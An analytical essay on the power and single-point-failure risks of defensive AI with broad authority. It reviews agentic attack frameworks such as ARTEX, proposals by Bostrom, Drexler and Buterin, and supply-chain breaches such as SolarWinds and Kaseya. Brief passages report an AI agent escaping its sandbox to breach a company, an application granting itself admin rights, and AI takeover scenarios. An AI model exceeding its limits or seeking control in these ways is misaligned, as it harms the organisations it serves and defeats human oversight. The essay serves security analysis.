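# Defensive AI with Broad Authority as a Source of Concentrated Power and Single-Point Failure

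## What is a defensive AI with broad authority, and why build one?

A defensive AI is a software system that uses machine learning to protect computers, networks or other infrastructure from attack. Simple forms are already in routine use. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) gives the examples of banks, whose models flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and email providers, whose models catch messages that try to trick people out of their passwords. More ambitious systems watch an entire network, conclude that an attack is under way and cut off the machines or accounts involved, possibly before any employee notices. To do this, they need authority from their owners to read data, draw conclusions and interfere with machines people depend on. That authority also gives power to whoever controls the system and determines how much harm it can do by mistake.

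### Seeing, deciding and acting

Defensive authority is what a network's owners permit a defensive system to see, decide and act on. These permissions are separate. Suppose a hospital's network connects ward computers, scanners, infusion pumps, a pharmacy database and the patient records. With permission to see, a security system can read all the traffic between them. With permission to decide, it can judge from the traffic whether an attacker controls a machine or account. With permission to act, it can isolate the machine, so that nothing else on the network can reach it, or revoke the account, so that its holder can no longer log in.

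An owner can grant any of these without the others. A system that can see everything but change nothing can only raise alarms, though it still handles a great deal of medical data. A system that can isolate any machine, but only when a person orders it, leaves the decision to that person. Permission to decide is the hardest to trace, because it can pass from people to software without anyone changing a setting. If the night-shift analyst approves every recommendation within two seconds, the software is making the decisions, even if hospital policy requires a person to make them.

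The hospital in this example has an integrated design, in which one system or operator controls the data, the decisions and the means of action. A divided design splits that control among several separately controlled services. One service might examine only email attachments, another might watch for logins from unusual places, and another might be able to isolate ward computers, but never pumps, for at most an hour. Each would be a bounded service, which performs one defined task with limited data, permissions, resources and time. If one administrator's password controls all the services, the design is still integrated, even if they run on separate servers.

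The blast radius of an action is the set of systems or people it can affect if it is wrong or hostile. Permissions determine its size, as an intrusion into a customer's account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, shows. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*, the attacker had taken over two service principals, which are accounts that belong to programs. The attacker used one of them to try to delete storage accounts more than 100 times in about seven minutes, and deleted most of the targeted accounts. The roles the customer had assigned to that identity allowed the deletions. Locks on particular resources blocked some attempts, because a lock prevents deletion even by an identity with broad access. In the hospital, an account that can isolate any machine has the whole hospital as its blast radius.

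### Misuse, capture and malfunction

Misuse occurs when the system's rightful operator abuses it. The hospital's management could search the traffic to find out which nurse wrote to a newspaper about staffing, or revoke a critic's account and cite a security alert. The software would be working as designed, so fixing faults or removing intruders would not stop the abuse. A check on misuse has to come from outside the chain of command, such as an auditor who can read a log that management cannot edit.

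Capture is control of the system by someone other than its legitimate overseers, such as an intruder, a faction or a vendor. A case from October 2026 shows why attackers want trusted tools. ConnectWise sells cloud backup and security services whose applications have standing access to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. A group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state obtained credentials for those applications and tried them at more than 2,250 customer organisations, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The group also tried guessing passwords, but all of its more than 151,000 attempts failed. The stolen credentials worked without any user signing in. Huntress, a security firm, found successful sign-ins at more than 300 organisations and saw an application give itself the highest administrator role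 at one of them. How the attackers got the credentials remains unclear.

A malfunction causes harm that nobody intended. For example, a scanner in the hospital might download a large update at three in the morning, and the system, because the traffic resembles data theft, might isolate every scanner of that model. Cyber security agencies of the UK, the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have warned about such failures in AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the agencies worry about excessively broad access, unpredictable behaviour, and errors that are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review. Agents have also gone beyond their assigned limits. One that a researcher was testing left its isolated environment and breached the software company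 WorkOS.

Misuse, capture and malfunction differ in who controls the system and whether that party intends the harm. In misuse, the rightful controller intends it. In capture, someone who has wrongfully taken control intends it. In malfunction, the rightful controller is still in control and does not intend it. Because of these differences, a remedy for one danger often fails against another. Better login security for administrators makes capture harder but does not stop managers who intend to misuse the system. Trying each update on ten machines first guards against malfunction, but an intruder with full administrator rights can skip the trial. A remote off switch would help if the system began isolating healthy scanners, but an attacker could also use it to leave the hospital undefended. A cap on how many machines the system may isolate in an hour is one of the few measures that helps in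 all three cases, because it limits the damage whatever the cause, although a real attack may exhaust the cap.

### How fast the attacks of autumn 2026 moved

The main argument for accepting such dangers is speed. In the second half of 2026, attackers began using agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) plan and carry out intrusions. The best known, ARTEX, appeared on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, on 26 July. Its stated purpose was penetration testing, in which testers attack an organisation at its request to find security gaps. Attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

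ARTEX runs in a loop, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*, which draws on Microsoft's analysis of 25 November. A planning agent consults a shared record of the findings so far and issues short instructions. Worker agents carry these out with ordinary hacking tools and write the results back into the record, and the planner then chooses the next step. The loop continues until the agents reach the goal or a preset limit.

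The most quoted figure comes from Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), which describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for the passwords programs use to identify themselves to one another. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) retold one of the intrusions. Five minutes after it began searching, the agent had found a leaked password, signed in as the application that owned it, and started taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store their keys. A batch of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but about 28 seconds later the agent succeeded with the right one, without human help.

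Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) made clear that the five minutes describe a single observed case, not the average of the incidents Microsoft studied. The seven minutes of deletions on Azure also come from one case, in which reconnaissance had taken about fifteen and a half hours. Google's researchers reported another single case, in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes. The FBI's figure of under three hours from initial targeting to privileged access applies to only "some" of the intrusions it knew of. An executive of Elastic, which sells security software, told MeriTalk that his company's research found attackers using stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. These figures measure the time between different events, so they cannot be combined into a typical speed of attack.

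In the same weeks, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a broader warning in its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026). CISA wrote that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but gave no count or time. It found that the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attackers' operations without changing their techniques or targets.

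The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reached much the same view six days earlier in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quoted the agency's statement that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The article also quoted the agency's observations that the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now, and that established good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Both observations weaken the case for drastic remedies.

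A test published on 1 December suggests that AI models can take over a network even when it has no easy openings. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, took it over in every completed run, with median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than it had intended. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond, so the test doesn't show whether a competent team would have caught the intruder. At a hospital that nobody monitors at weekends, though, a 15-hour attack could finish before staff returned.

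Fast attacks can also be countered without a faster responder. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* argued that the service holding the data should refuse any request outside the requester's assigned task, without first establishing whether an attack is in progress. In the five-minute case, this would have meant giving the application narrower rights or disabling the leaked password. This is a good objection to arguments based on the particular figures that advocates of automatic defence like to cite, but a weaker one when an intruder has taken over an account with a legitimate need for the data, as many hospital accounts have.

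### Defences that act by themselves

Nouri proposed a "digital immune system" for the United States, in which models would learn the normal behaviour of a power grid or a laboratory, detect departures from it and contain the threat before people know something is wrong. Because these models would be embedded deep in critical infrastructure, he also asked their builders to harden them against tampering, which concedes that capture is a real danger. The NCSC has published a similar vision in which, according to FutureScot, "red" agents would search systems for weaknesses while "blue" agents detected and contained breaches at machine speed. The British government plans a national programme of this kind called Cyber Shield.

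Commercial products already hold some of the hospital system's permissions. Microsoft's Defender XDR, a security suite for organisations, includes a function called automatic attack disruption, which combines signals from email, accounts and machines. When its confidence is high, it can disable a user's account or block a compromised machine from communicating with others, and staff can reverse the step afterwards. Darktrace, a British company, sells a system that learns each device's usual traffic and can block unusual connections or quarantine the device. Customers choose whether it acts alone or waits for a person to confirm. Both products can take only a short list of containment measures without a person's approval, but these can still leave a nurse without a working machine.

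Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, does not think autonomous defence is mature enough to rely on, and expects AI to favour attackers in the short term. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he attributes this more to what organisations will tolerate than to technology. An attacker loses little if its agent breaks something, but a defender who takes the same risks may bring down the service they are meant to protect. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the least risky first, often those that only advise a person. Many organisations lack the knowledge to do even this. Before software may close an unused network route in the hospital, for example, somebody has to show that no ventilator or laboratory depends on it, and Chismon named such proofs as a subject for research. CISA's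 alert recommends that organisations authorise named people to carry out containment steps approved and tested beforehand, and likewise does not go as far as recommending autonomous responders.

Another argument for broad authority is that a system with access to email, login records and network traffic can connect signs of an intrusion that look innocent on their own, such as an email, a login and a burst of traffic to the pharmacy database. Elastic reports that two thirds of security teams lose a full day every week assembling data from disconnected tools. The company has a product to sell, but CISA also tells organisations to collect their logs in one protected place. Staffing is another reason, since a small hospital cannot employ analysts around the clock. Small hospitals may not be the first to benefit, however. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reported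 from the NCSC's annual review that the agency expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence.

These arguments support automatic containment and shared information, but they do not settle whether one system must hold both. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people tend to picture advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals, whereas AI development in practice produces services, which are systems that perform particular tasks within limits on resources and time. In his view, a large enough collection of services, including services that develop new ones, could match the abilities expected of a general agent, and he extended the argument to security against hostile AI. For the hospital, this would mean replacing the one system that reads, judges and isolates with several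 that each do part of the work. A service that spots a suspicious login would then have to give another service, under different control, enough evidence to justify isolating the machine, and the attacker would be at work in the meantime.

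## Does protection against dangerous AI require concentrated power?

A hospital can choose whether to split its defences among several services, but some writers think humanity may not have that choice with its worst dangers, because only an authority able to watch everyone and overrule any government could prevent them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a detailed argument for building such powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though he stopped short of recommending them. The paper concerns technology in general and discusses AI both as one possible danger and as the tool that would make watching everyone affordable.

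### Bostrom's argument for policing and global governance

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far through luck rather than careful policy.

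His first premise is the hypothesis itself. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade.

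The second premise describes the default condition, which has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law. No mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests conflict. And people's motives vary so much that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, so even certain punishment would not deter them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

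He also considers dangers other than lone destroyers. A weapon might give whichever state struck first a decisive advantage, so that even peaceful governments would be tempted to use it. Millions of people might each gain a little from an activity that ruins the climate. A careful experiment might go wrong in a way nobody foresaw.

According to the third premise, milder remedies cannot give general protection. Halting all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones gains time, but fails wherever destruction keeps its advantage over defence. Reducing the number of would-be destroyers helps little. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to bring down civilisation with a given weapon, and Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude (one person, ten, a hundred and so on) as about equally likely. Halving their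 number lowers it by only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30). If the threshold could lie anywhere across three to six orders, halving the group would cut the risk by roughly 5 to 10 per cent, the reduction Bostrom gives.

The two remaining remedies are extremely effective preventive policing, which would stop individuals, and strong global governance, which would restrain states. Some dangers would require both. For example, if one person could release a pathogen that kills billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

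Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI classifies the wearer's movements and surroundings in real time and sends suspicious footage to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch police or a drone. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost $140 a person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. This would be an integrated design on the largest possible scale, and a failure could harm the whole population.

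He also argues that waiting is risky, because such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. International agreement could take longer still. The superpowers lived for decades with an acknowledged risk of nuclear annihilation and achieved only limited disarmament. States might therefore build the capacity early and leave most of it unused.

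### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom discusses the drawbacks of these powers only briefly because he considers them well known, but the ones he lists are severe. Better tools of social control could protect a despotic regime from rebellion. A world government would be a single point of failure, meaning a component whose fault or capture endangers everything that depends on it. If a pernicious ideology or an interest group captured that government, the new rulers might never allow an alternative to be tried. Even an unused surveillance system creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on.

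He offers two replies. First, the system could require several independent parties to consent before it operated, and could give each official only the information the task required. Second, a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. The second reply works only if the safeguards survive the panic, when officials would have the best excuse for suspending them.

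By Bostrom's own account, his argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. A camera that can recognise a bomb-maker can also recognise a dissident, so that limit would have to come from law and from whoever controls the software. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

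The intrusions of autumn 2026 show that AI agents can help attackers work faster, but nothing in them approaches the death of 15 per cent of humanity, so they do not settle the question. Bostrom also accepts that narrower measures can reduce particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needed a synthesis machine at home. His case for universal surveillance applies to dangers that nobody can identify in advance or control at a bottleneck. Someone who thinks most dangers will have bottlenecks can accept much of his reasoning and still reject universal surveillance.

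### Drexler's four steps

In section 32 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler proposes a different route to safety, arguing that hostile superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability. He assumes that AI services with far superhuman abilities can exist before any agent combines such abilities with its own goals. People could then use these services to prepare, in four steps.

The first step is a design competition between simulated attackers and defenders. A "red team" of AI systems looks for ways to attack, and a "blue team" designs security measures to stop the attacks. Drexler would bias the simulated physics in the attackers' favour and give the defenders far greater resources, so that a defence that wins in simulation should have an ample margin in reality. The competition would need to explore nearly every weapon that technology could ever make possible.

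The second step is to deploy the resulting security services before the agents they are meant to contain exist, and to give the services more physical and computing resources than they need.

The third approach is physically oriented surveillance, which aims to establish an upper limit on what an untrusted actor could physically do. For instance, inspectors who don't understand an AI system's plans could still know that its owners lack the machinery and materials to build a dangerous weapon. This could be far less intrusive than recording every conversation, although someone would still have to inspect private laboratories and factories.

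The last step is physical enforcement, which means using enough resources to stop a threat before it matures. Drexler expects crude measures to require strong interventions or tight restrictions on what people may possess. He hopes better-designed measures could be milder.

Drexler's proposal avoids giving one AI agent control of the world, which he considers unworkable and dangerous. He argues that nobody could define human values in a way that everyone accepted, and that powerful countries would probably attack such a project before it succeeded. He takes from Bostrom's earlier work the idea of a "superpower", an ability so far beyond everyone else's combined that only one party can hold it at a time. In a prepared world, he argues, a hostile superintelligence would have no superpower, because the defences would already be too strong. But his alternative still concentrates power, because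 defences that can overwhelm any opponent give something very like a superpower to whoever commands them.

Drexler does not say who that would be. He calls the services "impartial" and acknowledges that they raise questions about security policy, physical enforcement, the entrenchment of constitutions and the coexistence of different legal systems, but he does not answer these questions or explain how rival states would agree to the arrangement. A constitution would at least have to settle who defines a threat, who may order the services to use force, and how people could stop them after a mistake. Elsewhere in the report, he notes that policymakers might divide complementary capabilities among organisations to make them depend on one another. Dividing security capabilities this way could prevent any one organisation from commanding the whole defence, provided the AI services did not collude.

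### Constant surveillance or a new agent?

Reviewers of Drexler's report have objected that his services would not stay as limited as he suggests. If one person had full access to services that can do almost anything, she could ask them to design a plague. To stop her, either other people's services would have to watch her constantly, or her own would have to refuse. The reviewers argue that a service that refuses its user's orders seems to be acting on its own goals, which would make it the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

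The second half of this dilemma is weak as it stands. Pharmacy software with no goals of its own can reject a lethal dose because a programmer has set a limit. The objection is stronger when a threat takes a form no programmer foresaw. The security system must then interpret ambiguous evidence, predict what an opponent will do and choose a response, possibly within minutes. A chain of narrow services might manage this, but together they would behave much more like an agent than any one of them does alone. Relying on fixed limits also leaves open who should set them.

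The point about surveillance is stronger, since Drexler's third step requires monitoring to continue indefinitely. He can reply that checking factories is less intrusive than checking people, which is a good reply for weapons that need large factories. But if one person could make a pathogen in a small laboratory, checking production sites would be almost the same as checking people.

Another criticism concerns the balance of power between countries. If the United States made a major advance in computer hardware and kept it secret, it alone could run the most powerful services, and the threat of retaliation would no longer restrain it. Even with equal technology, the side that moved first might win, and a country trying to stop it might have to dominate the world for a while. Drexler assumes that responsible organisations will reach the powerful services well before everyone else and can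 prepare unopposed. He says much less about what happens if several organisations arrive at once, or if the responsible ones later change their leaders.

### Does limiting what investigators see remove the power?

Drexler's 2024 essay *Security without Dystopia* addresses the informational part of the problem, arguing that people need not choose between invasive surveillance and vulnerability. AI systems inside a secured environment would search rich data for signs of hijackings, bombs or bioterrorism, and could report only specific evidence of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions, each tied to a case. Strong evidence would unlock more data, much as a court can order a witness to hand over records, and several parties would have to agree to sensitive steps. The essay draws on structured transparency, a family of techniques for revealing selected information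 while keeping the rest hidden.

This would remove some power from investigators. An officer could not read a former partner's messages or list everyone who attended a protest on his own authority. The essay therefore answers one of the strongest objections to Bostrom's Panopticon, where officers can watch the footage.

A smaller, less visible group of people would still control the search, and the AI systems would still read everything. Whoever wrote the definition of a threat could add a political party to it, and whoever updated the models could make them report people who fitted no published definition. The parties whose consent unlocks the data would become more powerful than the investigators they restrain. Requiring several of them to agree protects the public only if they would refuse one another's improper requests, so three agencies under one minister may offer little more protection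 than one agency.

Drexler also says almost nothing about action. His sketch ends when the information reaches unidentified "decision-makers". He accepts that large systems would be complex, have more ways to fail and need to earn people's trust. His Cold War examples show how such arrangements can work. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites and left their silos visible to satellites, and each was strong enough to end the arrangement if the other cheated. Citizens have no comparable power over their own security service unless courts, elections or independent inspectors provide it.

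### Buterin's decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants to avoid creating the central authority. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) called for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means developing protective technologies faster than harmful ones and spreading them widely. He thinks that when attack is easier than defence, somebody will eventually present himself as the protector and stay in charge permanently. He objects to Bostrom's tag because "the center is often itself the source of risk". As evidence he cites Covid, when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The example shows how far a central error can spread, though not that dispersed decisions would have been better.

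His imagined pandemic of 2042 illustrates the alternative. Air filters in most buildings have already slowed transmission. People carry testers that can detect the new virus after a software update, and wear a mask when the device beeps. If 60 per cent of people do this, each infected person passes the virus to fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies away. Nobody needs to know where everyone has been or force the remaining 40 per cent to comply.

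Where such a technology works, it removes concentrated power more completely than Drexler's proposals do. An air filter, for example, can protect people without anyone having to identify who is sick. In computing, Buterin recommends sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets a specification. Both can prevent an intrusion without giving anyone the right to monitor users. But they would not have stopped every attacker who used a leaked password, because proving that code is correct does not narrow an account's permissions.

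Some power would also shift to whoever supplied the testers' updates, because millions of people would depend on that supplier. Buterin acknowledges that many of the leading defensive technologies are proprietary, and he wants public funding for open alternatives. He would also make the owners of equipment liable if an AI took it over and used it to cause a catastrophe. This would give a hospital, for example, a strong reason to secure its machines without giving the government control of them, although courts would have to decide how much security was enough.

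Buterin is more willing to centralise if dangerous AI might arrive within a few years. If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one without military ties. The bodies could not authorise some chips and not others.

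The design makes favouritism difficult, because nobody could exempt a particular army or company. But all three signatures are necessary, so each body would have the power to halt most of the world's advanced computing by refusing to sign. An intruder who disabled one signing system might do the same. A pause would also stop defensive AI on the affected chips, unless the defenders had kept other hardware. Buterin calls both this measure and liability stopgaps, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

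Buterin has since put more weight on spreading technology. His later essay "Balance of power" treats protection against concentrated power as a key condition of safe progress, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies*. CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reported that the essay proposes to "mandate more diffusion" by forcing companies to share technology. A government would have to enforce the mandate, but this would take much less power than universal surveillance. A harder problem is that some technologies help attackers as much as defenders, and spreading those would enlarge the group that worries Bostrom.

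Bostrom and Buterin therefore disagree mainly about how often protection can succeed when some people do not take part. An epidemic dies out if enough people wear masks. But protection against a weapon that one person can use to kill billions may have to stop every attempt, and a voluntary system will miss some.

### Does an attacker need only one weak domain?

Another objection applies to both Buterin and Drexler. Defenders have to protect every domain through which an AI might cause a catastrophe, including computers, biology and public opinion, while an attacker can choose the weakest. If there are ten domains and each defence independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Making nine defences nearly perfect would not help much if the tenth domain remained open.

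In response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills most or all of humanity, Buterin disputed how easily an AI could win in any of these domains. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski, in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, wrote that Buterin examined biotechnology, hacking and persuasion in turn and concluded that success was far from certain. Demski thought this was the wrong test because a superintelligence would probably find a better method than the ones discussed. If so, defending the listed domains would not ensure safety, and simulated attackers could miss the method too.

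Defenders have more chances to detect an attack that takes many steps. An AI that wanted to seize lasting control might have to steal computing power, acquire money, recruit helpers and survive the response. If defenders had an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing each of ten steps, the AI would complete all ten unnoticed only about 11 per cent of the time. This favours having several defences, since any one of them can expose the attack. Several defences offer little protection against a single act that cannot be undone, such as the release of an extremely lethal virus.

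Drexler's physical surveillance partly answers Demski, because limiting machinery and materials can block methods that nobody has thought of. The limit has to include resources that an attacker could take from others. An AI that owned no factory might hack into one, or persuade its managers to make what it needed. Physical controls would then depend on computer security and human judgement, either of which could be the weak domain.

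The argument does not by itself favour a central defender. One organisation in charge of every domain might notice that a theft of computing time was connected to an unusual order for DNA, but it might also overlook the same domain everywhere. Separate defenders could disagree about where the danger was, which makes it more likely that one of them looks in the right place but harder for them to respond together quickly.

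### The case for a state-led programme

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny argued that the US government should develop its own ability to assess the dangers of advanced AI and prepare defences with its allies. There are good reasons to give a government this job. It can combine secret intelligence with technical tests, pay for protection that no company could sell at a profit, and compel an uncooperative company to act. Companies that assess their own models have a commercial interest in the result. Bostrom also warns that if a government waits for voluntary cooperation, the danger may develop faster than the agreement.

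The programme could add to the danger if other countries saw it as preparation for attack. A system that can find weaknesses in American networks can probably find them in Chinese ones, and neither government can easily prove that it will use the knowledge only for defence. Buterin is especially critical of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should gain a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. He argues that this plan could combine the risks of a race with those of centralisation. He also considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from safety rules.

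A state can also lose control of its own defences. Bostrom notes that during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the coup's leaders at one point held all three of the briefcases used to control Soviet nuclear weapons. An AI system that could carry out orders without officers and technicians would remove some of the people who might refuse to help such a coup. Sharing the programme among allied governments would make it harder for one of them to misuse the common parts, but each could still turn its own part against its citizens.

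The case for state leadership is strongest for work that requires little authority over anyone's machines, such as testing models, warning hospitals about new methods of attack and paying for repairs to widely used software. Permission to read private traffic continuously or to disable equipment would need a separate justification, because a government can discover a danger without having the power to act against it everywhere.

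## How does privileged security software fail everywhere at once?

Millions of computers in hospitals, banks and government offices already run software that can read their data, block their programs and cut them off from the network. Since 2020, intruders have used such products to enter customers' networks, the US government has banned one because of who might control it, and faulty updates to others have grounded flights and taken websites offline. A defensive AI would need similar permissions and would probably reach its machines through similar channels, so these cases are evidence of what could go wrong with it.

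### Permissions, updates and reach

The kernel is the core of an operating system such as Windows, and it controls memory, files and hardware for every other program. Most programs run outside it, in "user mode". If a word processor in user mode tries to read memory it isn't allowed to, Windows closes it and the rest of the computer keeps running, but the same mistake inside the kernel stops the whole machine.

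Security companies accept this risk because running in the kernel lets their products see and control more. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a security product in the kernel can see every program that starts and every file that changes, and can stop malware before it reaches the disk. It can also load early during startup, and so catch malware that tries to run before the defences do. Management tools need administrator rights on every machine they manage because they install programs, change settings and restart machines for an IT department.

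Both kinds of product receive instructions remotely. Security vendors send out new detection rules because attackers keep changing their methods, and IT departments want to repair computers without visiting each one. Both are also most useful when they are on every machine, because an intruder can start from a single unprotected computer, and technicians have to maintain by hand any computer the management tool doesn't cover.

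The software's permissions determine how much harm a bad instruction can do to one machine, the number of installations limits how many machines it can harm, and the speed of delivery determines how many receive it before somebody intervenes. If a hospital's 4,000 computers all accept a faulty update within a minute and the staff need ten minutes to notice, all 4,000 fail. Sending the update to 40 computers an hour before the rest would have given the staff time to stop it, and only those 40 would have failed. A vendor with thousands of customers can cause the same failure at all of them.

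### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that organisations use to monitor their networks and manage the devices on them. Intruders entered the company's network as early as January 2019, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

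In October 2019 the attackers tested whether they could add code to Orion, and in February 2020 they began adding a back door, a hidden means of remote access. According to SolarWinds, they put a program into the system that automatically turns source code into the finished product, and this program inserted the back door. They did not change the source code that SolarWinds' programmers wrote and could inspect. Customers could download the infected updates from late March to early June. The updates came from SolarWinds, so a customer who checked their origin would have found nothing wrong.

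After installation, the back door did nothing for about two weeks. Then it collected information about the customer's network and tried to contact a server the intruders controlled. The intruders used the information they received to pick which customers to spy on, and sent them more malware. A security firm found the first evidence of the campaign in November 2020.

Nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update, and many news reports wrongly gave this as the number hacked. SolarWinds estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100. Some customers had downloaded the update without installing it, and others had installed it on a server with no internet access, where the back door could not contact anyone. A sample of internet address look-ups suggested that only a very small proportion of the rest had communicated with the intruders' server. SolarWinds had an interest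 in a low figure, but CISA (2021), in a joint statement with other US agencies, also reported that the later activity had affected far fewer than 18,000 customers. A National Security Council official later said that nine federal agencies were among the victims.

Less than 1 per cent of the 18,000 exposed customers were exploited, but most of the others escaped because the intruders were not interested in them. GAO pointed out that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations. The number of customers exposed is therefore more relevant than the number exploited when deciding how much authority to give a product like Orion, because the next intruder may want to destroy things. The servers without internet access were better protected, because the back door needed that access regardless of what the intruders intended.

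Since the 2020 attack, SolarWinds has started building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results. An intruder in the build system would have to make the same change in all three to go unnoticed. This divided design inside the vendor guards well against an attack like the one in 2020, but a change to the source code itself would end up in all three builds.

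### Kaseya and later attacks through management tools

Kaseya sells VSA, a tool for managing computers remotely. Many of its customers are managed service providers, firms that look after computers for dentists, restaurants and other small businesses. On 2 July 2021, criminals associated with the REvil gang used VSA to spread ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them.

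According to Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details*, the attackers exploited unknown flaws to get past the login on VSA servers and issue commands. They then used the product's normal functions without needing to alter its code. The security researcher Beaumont (2021) reported in *Kaseya supply chain attack delivers mass ransomware event to US companies* that the attackers shut administrators out of the server and created a task named "Kaseya VSA Agent Hot-fix", which delivered the ransomware to the managed machines as if it were an update.

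Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021) explains that Kaseya required customers to exempt VSA's working folders from antivirus scans. The ransomware arrived in those folders. Such exemptions are common because security products sometimes mistake a management tool for malware, but this one meant that whoever controlled VSA could also get past the antivirus software.

Kaseya counted fewer than 60 direct customers and fewer than 1,500 downstream businesses affected by the attack, according to The Record's *Kaseya*. It had more than 35,000 customers, which managed between 800,000 and 1,000,000 small businesses, according to Security Affairs. On these figures, the attack reached roughly 0.2 per cent of those small businesses. The exact toll is uncertain because Sophos had evidence of more than 70 affected service providers but only about 350 other affected organisations.

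The attack worked only on servers that customers ran themselves, so not all of the million businesses were exposed. Kaseya also limited the damage by telling those customers to switch their servers off and shutting down its own cloud service. Even so, at the upper end of Kaseya's count, each hijacked customer led to about 25 more victims that had never bought anything from Kaseya. The company already knew of one of the flaws because Dutch researchers had reported it, and they were still working through the disclosure process when the attack began (Cisco Talos, 2021).

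Attackers have continued to use this kind of tool. In June 2025, CISA warned that ransomware gangs had exploited unpatched copies of SimpleHelp, a remote-support program, to reach the customers of a company that supplies billing software to utilities. In the ConnectWise intrusions of October 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to get the same kind of access.

### Kaspersky and control by a government

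A vendor may also have to obey a government that its customers distrust. Kaspersky, a Russian company, makes antivirus software that was once popular in the United States. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove it, and Congress then extended the ban to the whole federal government. In June 2024 the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling its security software to anyone in the country and required it to stop sending updates to existing American customers from 29 September.

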